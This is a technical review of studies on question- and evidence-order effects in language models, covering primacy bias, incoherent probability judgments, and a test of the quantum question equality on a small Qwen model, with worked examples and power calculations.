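In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of evidence affects models' verdicts, using trials from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, received the evidence in three rounds and chose to convict or acquit after each. Cheng and colleagues report significantly higher conviction rates when the evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first than when the order was reversed. This held for large and small models, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule.

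Only the last round fairly tests the effect of order, because until then the two conditions have seen different evidence. In the first round, GPT-5 with the Bayesian instructions convicted in 87% of cases when the prosecution's evidence came first and in 22% when the defence's did, but a perfect Bayesian would also show a large gap then. Cheng and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a primacy bias, in which early evidence counts for too much. They also observe that conviction rates dropped sharply when weaker evidence followed, but ordinary updating could produce such a drop too. Since the models gave a verdict in every round, some of the effect may come from sticking to an earlier verdict rather than from the order of the evidence.

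Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) avoid that complication and test much newer models in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* A model reads ten short results from biology, then states the probability that a hypothesis is true, for example that a drug raises the activity of a certain gene. One result is compelling and the other nine are neutral. In 768 cases, they put the compelling result in position 1, 4, 7 or 10 and kept the others in the same order.

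The effect is measured in decibans, a logarithmic unit for odds in which an increase of 10 decibans multiplies the odds by ten. A positive number means the model gave the hypothesis a higher probability when the compelling result came first. The last column shows how far the average effect would move a belief of 50%.

| Model | Effect of coming first, in decibans | 95% interval | From 50%, equivalent to |
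|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
| **GPT-5.6-Sol** | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | 49.8% |
| **Qwen3, with reasoning** | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | 51.2% |
| **Qwen3, without reasoning** | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | 54.0% |

These effects are small, and GPT-5.6-Sol shows no detectable effect. But the test is easy, because the other nine results don't conflict with the compelling one. An average near zero could also mean that shifts in opposite directions in different cases cancel out.

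A model can forecast accurately and still show order effects. Igoe and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen3 on their task, and the version with the most accurate forecasts had the largest order effect of any model they tested, at +1.01 decibans. Written reasoning seemed to reduce primacy by about half a deciban, both in the original Qwen3 and in a trained version, although the trained version then gave slightly more weight to later evidence.

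Vitali and Banaji told their models to reply with only numbers in a fixed format. If reasoning also weakens question-order effects, models that reason before answering could show smaller effects than theirs did. Igoe and colleagues' results can't confirm this because their models answered only one question in each case.

### Which of these answers could test the quantum model?

The four experiments changed the order of different things and collected different kinds of answer.

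| Study | What changed places | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vitali and Banaji | Questions | Stated probabilities |
| Sandhan and colleagues | Questions | Ratings on a five-step scale |
| Cheng and colleagues | Evidence | Convict or acquit |
| Igoe and colleagues | Evidence | Stated probabilities |

None of these studies reports how often each pair of yes-or-no answers occurred in each question order. Testing the QQ equality requires those frequencies, which can't be recovered from average probabilities. Cheng and colleagues collected yes-or-no decisions, but only on one question, whether the defendant was guilty.

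Converting the stated probabilities to yes or no answers wouldn't solve the problem. If every posterior above 50% counted as a yes, nearly all of Claude's answers about the surgeon would be yes in both orders, and the order effect would disappear. A useful test needs pairs of questions on which the model's answers vary, and Kang had the same difficulty in a pilot test of the QQ equality.

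## How can an interference term be measured in a model and told apart from noise?

A researcher can calculate both the interference term and the QQ imbalance q from six probabilities, three for each order. With A first, these are the probabilities of a yes to A, of a yes to B after a yes to A, and of a yes to B after a no to A. The other three are the same probabilities with A and B swapped. It is harder to identify what else might have affected these probabilities, and the possible causes depend on the readout.

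### Reading the six numbers directly

Kang describes how to get all six readings from next-token probabilities. The researcher asks A and looks up the probability of a yes. The researcher then writes "yes" into the conversation as the model's reply, asks B and looks up the probability of a yes to B, and repeats this step with "no" as the reply to A. The same procedure with B asked first gives the other three readings.

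Take the repetition model again, with a copying rate of 0.3 and first-asked probabilities of 0.50 for A and 0.70 for B. The readings for B would be 0.79 after a yes to A and 0.49 after a no, so

interference term for B = 0.70 − (0.50 × 0.79 + 0.50 × 0.49) = 0.70 − 0.64 = +0.06

The readings for A would be 0.65 after a yes to B and 0.35 after a no. The imbalance is therefore

q = (0.50 × 0.21 + 0.50 × 0.49) − (0.70 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.35) = 0.35 − 0.35 = 0

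If the researcher had asked A and B in separate calls and multiplied the probabilities, q would also be zero, but every model would pass the test this way. The calculated probability of disagreement would be 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.50 whichever question came first.

Token probabilities are computed without random sampling, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same q and there is no standard error to report. Small uncertainties remain, partly because some probability goes to tokens other than "yes" and "no". Kang therefore calculates the lowest and highest q that any division of this leftover probability could produce. For a few question pairs, Kang also compared the token probabilities with 200 sampled conversations per order. Kang later found that generating many conversations in one batch could distort the samples, but rerunning the checks one conversation at a time led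 to the same conclusions.

Wording is the larger source of uncertainty. Even if q is exact for one prompt, a paraphrase may give a different value. To draw conclusions about the questions themselves, a researcher has to test several wordings and treat those wordings as the sample.

### Counting answers

Without access to token probabilities, the researcher has to run many conversations in each order and count the answers. The interference term and q are then each a difference between two observed shares. These estimates vary with the random sampling of tokens as well as with the wording.

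If the two answers disagree half the time, a disagreement rate based on n conversations has a variance of 0.25/n. The variances of the two orders add up, so the standard error of q is √(0.5/n), or about 0.71/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true imbalance of 0.02 at the 5% level, the researcher needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 9,800 conversations per order

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power.

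| Conversations per order | Standard error of q | Imbalance detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0 points | 14.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 2,500 | 1.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 9,800 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |

Testing the QQ equality takes fewer conversations when the two answers disagree less often, about 6,300 per order if they disagree 20% of the time. The interference term is usually larger and so easier to detect. The 6-point term in the example would take about 960 conversations per order. A study can therefore clearly establish an order effect and still provide very little evidence about the QQ equality.

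### Failing to find an imbalance

Suppose a study with 200 conversations per order estimates q at 0.05. That is one standard error from zero, so the result is consistent with the QQ equality, but it is also consistent with a true q of 0.14. A non-significant result shouldn't count as support for the equality, because the smaller the study, the more likely it is to miss a real violation.

An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the imbalance q is large enough to matter, and tries to reject it. The researcher chooses in advance a margin within which q would be too small to matter, for example ±0.02. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that q is at or below −0.02 and one of the hypothesis that q is at or above +0.02. At the 5% level, the tests reject both hypotheses exactly when the 90% confidence interval for q lies inside the margin.

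If answers disagree half the time, a study needs at least about 3,400 conversations per order for its interval to be narrow enough to pass, even if its estimate of q is exactly zero. To have an 80% chance of passing when q really is zero, it needs about 10,700 per order. The Clinton–Gore poll would also fail, because its 90% interval for q runs from about −4.9 to +4.3 points.

Kang uses a margin of ±0.02 because Wang, Solloway and colleagues simulated people who only partly revised their answers and found imbalances below 0.015. The equality counts as satisfied if the whole range of possible q lies inside the margin, violated if the whole range lies outside, and indeterminate otherwise. Kang's range reflects leftover token probability, but the same rule works for a confidence interval. The exact margin is debatable, but choosing it before seeing the data matters more than its exact value.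 Jhang did this in the study of updating by setting the smallest movement of interest at 5 percentage points.

### Why percentages need another assumption

The QQ equality concerns how often two answers differ, and stated percentages don't show this. The projective model also has no rule for where the belief arrow goes after an answer of "50%".

Costello and Watts (2017), in *Mathematical invariants in people's probabilistic reasoning*, assume that the probability of a yes to both questions equals the first estimate people gave times the second. This allows the second estimate to depend on the order of the questions, but not on whether the first answer was yes or no.

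That assumption can distort the result. In the copying model above, the second-asked probabilities are 0.64 for B and 0.56 for A. Multiplying gives disagreement rates of 0.50 and 0.476, so q appears to be 0.024, which is outside Kang's margin, when it is really zero. Applied to the Clinton–Gore shares, the same method turns an imbalance of −0.3 points into one of +3.4, because people who trusted one man mostly trusted the other and the method doesn't account for that.

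A researcher can avoid the multiplication by asking for a percentage only on B, after either having the model answer A with yes or no or writing each possible answer to A into the prompt. The only remaining assumption is that a model that states 64% has a 64% chance of saying yes, which may well be false, as GPT-4o's forecasts of its own diaper purchases suggest.

*Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) presents a quantum sequential sampler, in which a person's inner probability follows quantum rules and a separate process turns it into a rating from 0 to 100. The rating starts from a distribution centred on 50 and drifts up or down at a rate set by the inner probability and a personal bias. The inner probabilities satisfy the QQ equality by design, except where a parameter reaches its limit, but the ratings needn't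 satisfy it. A violation in stated percentages would therefore not refute this model.

Huang and colleagues fitted the new model to the judgments of 1,162 people, each of whom gave 78 probabilities for Joe Biden or Donald Trump winning various states in 2020. They compared models by BIC, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. The Bayesian Sampler, a classical rival in which people combine mental samples with a prior, averaged 662.94 per person. The new model averaged 618.32 without interference and 616.53 with it.

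About 96% of the improvement thus came without any interference, presumably in large part from the better account of how people turn a belief into a number. Interference still significantly improved the fit for 576 people, when chance alone would produce about 58, so it may capture something real in some of them. But an interference term calculated directly from stated percentages is likely to reflect mostly how people turn beliefs into numbers.

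### A bias that repetition won't remove

Averaging over many calls removes random scatter from stated percentages, but not a consistent pull toward 50%, like the one in the noise model of Costello and Watts. Suppose a model's inner probabilities are 0.20 for A, 0.90 for B if A is true and 0.10 for B if it is false. They are coherent, and they make B's probability 0.26. Now suppose the model moves every number a fifth of the way toward 0.50 before stating it. It states 0.26 for A, 0.82 and 0.18 for the two conditional probabilities, and 0.308 for B. The law of total probability then appears to fail:

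0.308 − (0.26 × 0.82 + 0.74 × 0.18) = 0.308 − 0.346 ≈ −0.04

This looks like an interference term of −4 points.

Language models seem to distort their probability estimates in roughly this way. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. They asked for one probability per prompt, such as that of A, of "A and B" or of "A or B". They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A and B) + P(B and not A) − P(B), which is zero by the law of total probability.

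All four models broke the rules, and their errors followed the pattern known from people. Sums with more added than subtracted terms came out further above zero. A pull toward 50% would explain this if most of the true probabilities are low. The Bayesian Sampler predicts it more generally, because its prior adds the same constant to every estimate. These constants cancel when a sum has as many added as subtracted terms, but one is left over in the sum above. Larger models had smaller errors. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) show GPT-4's results beside human ones in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, and caution that such failures may reflect how a query is phrased or how the model is evaluated, not a basic lack of ability.

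A pull toward 50% is harder to use as an explanation when the total probability of B falls outside the range between its two conditional probabilities. In classical probability, the total is a weighted average of those two, so it must lie between them whatever the probability of A. Moving all the numbers toward 50% by the same fraction keeps them in the same order, so it can't push the total outside that range. A quantum interference term can, as *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) points out for the prisoner's dilemma. Such a result would still need an explanation after random error was ruled out, but it would be a better reason to look for interference than a gap of a few points.

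### Seven recent models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether much newer models obey the law of total probability, and separated lasting inconsistency from the effects of wording. LawZero, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals, and its training would penalise inconsistent probabilities. Potash wanted to know how consistent models already are without such training.

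In one example, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. One of them, a gazette, is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from the records it sees. In separate calls, Potash asked for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that the gazette is careful, the probability that it is careless, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct answers fit together:

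0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Other items used a log of machine faults, a table of counts, or a claim with several linked parts. They used invented names so that models couldn't answer from memory. Some items stated every number, while others used only words such as "usually". A computer program supplied the true probability for each.

The residual is the log-odds of the model's direct answer minus the log-odds of the sum built from its other answers. When the probabilities are near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of about 2.5 percentage points. Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, and the main comparison covers 90 items.

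A residual can arise because a model's answers vary with the wording or because its judgments really don't fit together. To separate the two, Potash asked some items in three wordings ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that"). The spread across wordings gives the rewording noise. Averaging a residual over three wordings reduces the variance due to noise to a third, and Potash subtracts what remains:

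(persistent residual)² = average of (mean residual over three wordings)² − (rewording noise)² / 3

The persistent residual is the typical size of the inconsistency that would remain after averaging over endless rewordings. All columns in the table are in log-odds except the percentage points.

| Model | Average size of residual | In percentage points | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
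|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| **DeepSeek V4-Pro** | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| **Grok 4.7** | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| **GLM 5.3** | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
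| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

(The persistent residual is a root mean square over a subset of items, which gives large errors more weight, so it can exceed the average in the first column.)

Gemini and GLM have equal average residuals and similar rewording noise. Without the correction, the formula would give about 0.40 for Gemini and 0.33 for GLM, but noise of 0.53 alone would produce 0.31. The correction reduces Gemini's figure to 0.28 and GLM's to 0.11, with an interval for GLM that includes zero. Asking several times and averaging the answers would remove much of GLM's inconsistency but much less of Gemini's.

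GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent models, and the difference between them wasn't significant. A persistent inconsistency was statistically detectable in GPT but not in Opus, even though GPT had the smallest average residual of all the models. GPT's answers varied so little with the wording that even a small inconsistency could be detected. Opus's estimate is zero, but its interval extends to 0.14, above the upper end of GPT's interval. Failing to detect an inconsistency in Opus therefore doesn't show that Opus is more coherent than GPT, just as a small study can't confirm that q = 0.

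The intervals are wide because they rest on only 83 comparisons from 57 items. The reasoning settings also differed, with Grok on low, GLM and DeepSeek on high, and the others on medium. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. GPT and Opus used about 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, and DeepSeek used about 16,900. Within each model, the wording that produced longer reasoning was neither more nor less coherent.

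Potash also found that inconsistency is a useful warning of error. When the residual exceeded 0.5, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the residual was below 0.1. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because two estimates that differ widely can't both be near the truth. A large residual also doesn't show which estimate to trust. In such cases, Gemini's sum was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time, but Haiku's was closer only 28% of the time.

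### Why a residual is not yet interference

Tull and Ozawa define an interference effect as a difference between the answers to B alone and the answers to B after A, and they warn against confusing even this with interference between quantum superpositions. Potash's residuals also measure a departure from the law of total probability, but they are not interference terms in this sense, because Potash put every question in a separate call and no answer could influence another. The conditional questions gave the model new evidence, for example that a "completely reliable check" had shown the gazette to be careful, rather than following an answer the model had already given.

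Some residuals also have an ordinary explanation. One item asked how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if charged slowly, whichever production line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, although its other answers correctly implied 0.605. The higher figure is the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, most of which came from the better line. DeepSeek had therefore answered a different question from the one Potash asked. This produced a residual of +0.30, larger than DeepSeek's persistent residual over all items.

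The residuals also followed no testable rule. They varied mostly from item to item, and direct answers averaged slightly above the sum for Haiku and slightly below it for Gemini. Fitting a separate free angle to each item would not help predict the next item's residual. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, use a single interference parameter for all three pairs of states a person judged, an assumption the data could have contradicted.

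Potash's correction for rewording would work just as well in a real order experiment. A researcher would ask each pair of questions in both orders, keeping the first answer in the conversation, and repeat this with several wordings. Any order effect that persisted across the wordings would be an interference effect in Tull and Ozawa's sense. The researcher could use the same conversations to check whether q stayed within a margin fixed beforehand. The test would be informative only if the probabilities of the model's answers were not already close to 0 or 1.

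## What happened when the quantum equality was tested on a language model?

Kang's July 2026 study appears to be the first to test the QQ equality on a language model while keeping the model's first answer in the conversation. The model violated the equality on 13 of 18 question pairs, but nearly all its answers were so close to certain that it is hard to tell what kind of process produced the violations.

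### From twelve readings to two tables

For each question pair, Kang takes the six token-probability readings that q requires, writing each possible first answer into the conversation as the model's own reply. This makes it possible to measure even the branch that follows a reply the model would give once in a million runs. Each branch then counts in proportion to its probability.

Gallup's 1996 questions about racial dislike ask whether only a few or many white people dislike black people, and vice versa. Kang gives each question a two-line key, "A = A few" and "B = Many", and tells the model to answer with exactly one letter.

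Kang then repeats all six readings with the letters swapped, so that A stands for "many". The swap shows whether the model is responding to the options or to the letters. For each question order, Kang averages the results from the two letter assignments with equal weight to produce the final table.

Kang does not multiply probabilities from separate conversations, because that would leave out the first answer's influence on the second, which Kang wants to measure. Kang also avoids pasting the whole exchange into one message, because the model would then receive the first answer as the user's text instead of its own reply.

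### The model and the questions

Kang tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with its written reasoning switched off. Ten of the 18 question pairs came from historical surveys, including the Clinton–Gore poll. Three more copied historical pairs but changed the names, for example to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, to check whether the model was repeating published results. The other five were new, and the model answered them with "Yes" or "No" instead of letters.

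Kang asked the model all 18 pairs of questions directly. For eight pairs tied to a particular year, Kang also told it to answer as an average American survey respondent would have in that year. A pair satisfied the equality if q was within ±0.02, a margin Kang had set beforehand. Less than a millionth of the probability went to tokens other than the two answers, so no verdict was indeterminate.

The table shows five of the pairs, in percentage points. The last column repeats Wang and Busemeyer's figures for people.

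| Question pair | Size of the two order effects, asked directly | q, asked directly | q, as a survey respondent | q in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are Clinton and Gore honest? | 28 and 46 | +18 | −57 | −0.3 |
| Are Blair and Brown honest? | 49 and 31 | +18 | −100 | – |
| Do many whites dislike blacks, and many blacks whites? | 22 and 19 | +0.1 | +65 | −1.9 |
| Affirmative action for minorities and for women | under 1 | +0.5 | 0 | +4.3 |
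| Should each of two job applicants get an interview? | 0 and 56 | +56 | – | – |

When Kang asked the questions directly, 5 of the 18 pairs satisfied the equality and 13 violated it. In 11 pairs, the imbalance was larger than the 15 points of the baseball poll, which had the largest imbalance among Wang and Busemeyer's six data sets. The persona didn't help, since of the eight pairs that Kang ran both ways, four violated the equality when asked directly and six did with the persona.

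The check for memorised polls found no clear problem, but it was weak. Kang had decided to flag a problem if changing the names altered the combined size of the two order effects by more than 0.30 in at least two of the three pairs. The change was 0.98 in one pair and 0.29, just under the threshold, in another.

Kang calls a pair saturated if one option has a probability above 0.99 in more than half of the readings. By this rule, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated when asked directly, and so were 7 of the 8 with the persona. The one exception in the direct test had a q of −0.89 and would also count as saturated at a threshold of 0.975. The exception under the persona, a 2008 pair about whether criticism had been too personal, had more varied answers and a q of −0.24. This pair is the closest the study comes to a fair test, and the model failed it, but a single pair is weak evidence.

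### A result that depends on the letters

The Clinton–Gore pair's q of +0.18 is the average of two much larger values with opposite signs, one from each label mapping. Under the first mapping, q was −0.56, so the model gave different answers about the two men 56 percentage points more often in one question order than in the other. Under the second, q was +0.92, an even larger imbalance in the opposite direction.

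The two measurements of the Clinton and Gore pair differed only in which letter meant "yes". If the second value had been +0.56, the average would have been zero, and the pair would have passed despite two large violations. Swapping the letters changed either q or the combined size of the order effects by more than 0.30 in 8 of the 13 pairs that used letters, and it changed the verdict in four pairs.

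Averaging over both mappings is still better than using one, because a researcher who used only one would not see the problem. But when the results from the two mappings differ this much, their average is hard to interpret as the model's opinion.

### An equality that holds where the quantum model fails

A historical pair that Kang labels s1-07 had a q of zero under both mappings. These are its averaged tables:

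| | Yes to both | Yes to A only | Yes to B only | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A first** | 0.387 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.613 |
| **B first** | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The probability of a yes was 0.387 for both questions when A came first and zero for both when B came first. Coming second therefore lowered the share of yes answers by 39 points for A and raised it by 39 points for B. The two answers never differed in either order, so q = 0 − 0 = 0.

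Multiplying the separate probabilities of "yes" to A (0.387) and B (zero) would have given a very different result. "Yes to A only" would have a probability of 0.387 in both orders, so the table would show no order effect. It would also show the model giving different answers to A and B in 39% of cases, although it never did so.

A respondent who always copies the first answer would produce exactly these tables. Kang notes that a q of zero doesn't show that a projective quantum model can fit the whole table. In this case, one can check, and it can't. The interference term for B is its probability when asked first minus its total probability after A, or 0 − 0.387 = −0.387. Its limit is twice the square root of the product of the two routes to a yes, and the route through "no" to A has probability zero:

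2 × √(0.387 × 0.000) = 0

Even if that zero was rounded down from 0.0005, the limit is only about 0.03. The table averages two label mappings, but averaging cannot raise the limit. So the language model passed the quantum model's best-known test on a pair of questions that the projective quantum model cannot describe.

Much of the apparent uncertainty in the 0.387 comes from averaging over the two letter mappings. Kang's figures for the separate mappings imply that, with A first, the probability of a yes was about 0.68 under one and 0.09 under the other, so the average doesn't represent a moderate opinion.

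### What near-certain answers do to q

A model that is completely certain gives the same pair of answers every time in a given order. The two answers then disagree either always or never, so q can only be 0, +1 or −1. Each order has four possible answer pairs, so the two orders have 16 possible combinations. Eight of these give q = 0, so a model whose fixed answers were chosen by coin tosses would satisfy the equality half the time. Of the 12 combinations with an order effect, four give q = 0, so a completely certain model that satisfies the equality is weak evidence for any theory.

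Failing the QQ equality test is more informative than passing it. In the projective model, the equality holds for every belief, including extreme ones, so near-certainty cannot explain a large imbalance. If Kang's token probabilities are the language model's beliefs, the projective model does not describe this language model correctly.

A defender of the quantum account could reply that the token probabilities exaggerate a more moderate belief. Exaggeration can create a violation where there was none. Suppose a respondent repeats the first answer on the second question with probability 0.2 and otherwise answers independently, saying yes to A with probability 0.45 and to B with probability 0.70. These answers satisfy the equality exactly. But if the readout turns every probability above one half into a certain yes and every other into a certain no, the resulting answers violate it.

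When A is asked first, its 0.45 probability of a yes becomes a no. The probability of a yes to B is then 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56, which becomes a yes, so the answers disagree. When B is asked first, its 0.70 probability of a yes becomes a yes. The probability of a yes to A is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.56, which also becomes a yes, so the answers agree. As a result, q is +1 instead of zero.

If the copying rate is 0.3, the probability of a yes to B after a no to A falls to 0.49, so the answer becomes a no. The answers now agree in both orders, and this small change in one rate has moved q from +1 back to zero, although the underlying process satisfies the equality in both cases. Kang therefore leaves open what produced the violations and didn't fit the formulas for uneven copying, which need answers that vary more.

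The limit on interference provides a test that certainty doesn't weaken in this way. When the first answer has a probability of 0.99, the projective model allows it to shift the second answer's probability by at most √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 10 percentage points. A larger shift would count against the projective model, even if q isn't calculated. The test would still depend on taking the token probabilities at face value.

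### Why was the model so certain?

The most likely cause is post-training, which turns a base model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the exact probabilities that models give to each whole number when asked for a random one. The instruction-tuned version spread its probability less evenly than the base version in all 15 model lines where both versions gave usable answers. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the tuned version of gemma-3-4b put practically all its probability on 17.

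Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, come closer to isolating the cause. They asked models to produce answers in given proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured how much of the resulting distribution was on the wrong options. For OLMo-2, the error was 24% in the base model and rose to 32%, 41% and 44% over three stages of post-training. More training alone doesn't explain the rise, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of further tokens, without instructions, had an error of 17%, slightly below the base model's 20%, while the instruction-tuned version's error was 54%.

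The case for post-training is good but indirect, because neither study used pairs of opinion questions and Kang didn't test the base version of the same model.

Forcing a choice between two options can also inflate certainty. If "yes" has a probability of 0.05, "no" has 0.0005 and other words share the rest, rescaling the two answers to sum to 1 gives "yes" 0.99. This can't have happened in Kang's study, because the other tokens had almost no probability. The instruction to answer with one letter may still have inflated certainty, because it didn't allow the model to write "it depends".

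Perhaps the model had firm opinions on some questions. A firm opinion shouldn't depend on which letters label the answers. This seems to hold for affirmative action, where q stayed near zero under both mappings, but firm opinions can't explain the Clinton–Gore result.

The letters can't be the whole cause, because four of the five new pairs were saturated when the answers were plain "Yes" and "No". Kang's choice of questions isn't the cause either. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open-weight models, including Kang's, short yes-or-no questions about 120 topics, such as "Is chess a sport?" When Kang's model was asked a question on its own, its answer had a probability of at least 0.99 in 1,575 of 1,800 cases (88%). Across all 19 instruction-tuned models, the share was 67%.

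Using a larger model doesn't solve the saturation problem, at least up to 72 billion parameters. The share of saturated answers was 91% for Qwen2.5-32B and 76% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only 42% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The two smallest models had no saturated answers. One of them, Qwen3-0.6B, gave uncertain answers to questions asked alone but followed its earlier answers closely. Changing its first answer from no to yes moved the probability of a second yes by 71 percentage points on average. A model can therefore be unsaturated at the first question and close to certain at the second, so researchers have to check both.

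### Could a different readout restore the spread?

Raising the temperature, the setting that flattens a model's probabilities before sampling, would not reduce the gaps enough. Jang and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o favoured one option by more than 14 units of log-odds, or odds of over a million to one. Reducing a gap of 14 to odds of 70:30 would take a temperature of about 14 / ln(70/30) ≈ 17, but the company's interface allows at most 2. A researcher with access to the probabilities could flatten them by any amount, but q would then depend on the amount chosen.

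Armstrong avoids the problem by measuring changes in log-odds. A rise from 0.99 to 0.9999 is a small change in probability but a large one in log-odds, so the influence of one answer on another remains measurable. This works well for studying influence, but it doesn't solve the problem for the QQ equality, which adds up probabilities and has no equivalent in log-odds.

Base models are a more promising choice because their answers are usually more spread out, but they aren't reliable samplers. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions, and all three base models failed both of the tasks with five unequal options. Even if a base model passed the QQ test, its tuned version, which is the one people talk to, might not.

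Researchers can also ask a model to describe a distribution of answers instead of sampling from it. On 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o in a single call how the public had answered. The error was 22%, compared with 46% when the model answered as 100 different people. But an order experiment needs the model's own answers to change with question order. A description of how people answer could satisfy the QQ equality because the model has information about polls, even if its own judgments violate the equality.

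The same worry applies to training on survey data. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that such fine-tuning brings a model's answers closer to those of human groups, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) presents it as a fix for answers that vary too little or too much. A model trained on people's answers in both question orders might learn the equality from the data. Such a model would be useful for simulating respondents but would provide poor evidence about how language models form judgments.

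Letting the model reason first is unlikely to help. *Beyond Averages* (2026) recommends direct answers over reasoning when the goal is to reproduce the variety of human responses.

### One model is not a population

Sampling one model many times produces varied answers if its probabilities are moderate, but it doesn't imitate a poll. Suppose half of a group of people trusts both Clinton and Gore and the other half trusts neither. A model that says yes for each man with probability 0.5 would match the group on either question alone. When asked both questions, nobody in the group would say yes to one and no to the other, but the model would do so in half of its conversations if its second answer didn't depend on its first.

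The model could match the group's answers to both questions by repeating its first answer. Its two answers would then agree because the second copied what it had just written, whereas people's answers agree because of opinions they held before the interview. The human evidence for the QQ equality also comes from the pooled answers of many people, and repeated samples from one model represent only one member of such a pool.

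Kang's persona described a single average American, so it didn't create a population either. A large set of different personas, or of different models, would be a closer equivalent. Each member would answer in both orders, so the mix of respondents would be identical in each order. Pollsters achieve this only approximately, by random assignment. If every member satisfies the equality, so does the whole set.

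The average q can be zero even when most personas violate the equality. For example, if 30 personas out of 100 have a q of +1, another 30 have −1 and the rest have zero, the average is zero. Kang therefore recommends reporting the results for individual members along with the average.

Personas don't always add much variety. When Jang and colleagues asked each persona the same question 50 times, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time. More detailed personas can produce more varied answers. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) measures the variety of answers on a five-point scale in bits, where 2.32 means that all five options are equally common. People scored 2.20, while models without a persona scored 1.24 regardless of temperature. Giving the models one questionnaire's worth of background raised their score to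 2.01.

A language model's answers can vary as much as people's do, but in the wrong way. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey and compared the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini with those of the same participants. People with similar profiles often disagree, and profiles explained only 19% of the variation in people's answers. The personas produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation as profiles explained in people. Asking the same persona again added only 12% as much variation as profiles left unexplained in people.

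A set of personas therefore exaggerates the differences between kinds of people and loses most of the differences within each kind. The QQ equality can still hold, since it allows any mixture. But finding q near zero in such a set does not reproduce the human result, because the underlying mixture is different.

### How far does the result extend?

Kang says the study covers one small model, 18 pairs of English questions and one readout, and doesn't establish whether language models are "quantum-like". Even for this model, the results depend heavily on the instructions. Armstrong found that a first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely in 12% of question pairs when Armstrong prompted Kang's model to answer as a survey respondent, and in 81% when the prompt described it as a helpful assistant. Five other models showed much smaller changes.

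No replication of the QQ test seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Armstrong cites Kang and uses a similar protocol, but studies how one answer influences another inside the model, not whether the equality holds. The design provides all six probabilities needed to calculate q for each pair. Calculating q from such data would extend Kang's test to 22 models and 120 topics. Llama-3.1-8B would be a good place to start, because more than half of its standalone answers were below the saturation threshold.

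## Could anchoring, copying and answer-label bias explain the effects?

The 13 violations in Kang's study count against both symmetric copying and the projective quantum model, because both imply that q is zero. But an earlier turn in a conversation can shift a later answer in other ordinary ways, most of which produce a different pattern in the data.

### What each mechanism predicts

Suppose again that a language model says yes to A with probability 0.50 and to B with probability 0.70 when each question comes first.

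Numerical anchoring moves a later estimate part of the way toward an earlier one. Suppose a model gives A 50% and B 70% when each is asked about first. If anchoring moves its second answer 30% of the way toward its first, it gives B 64% when B comes second and A 56% when A comes second. Copying the first number 30% of the time produces the same averages. A researcher can tell the two apart by looking at individual conversations, because copying repeats the first number exactly in some of them and leaves the second answer unchanged in the rest, whereas anchoring shifts every second answer a little.

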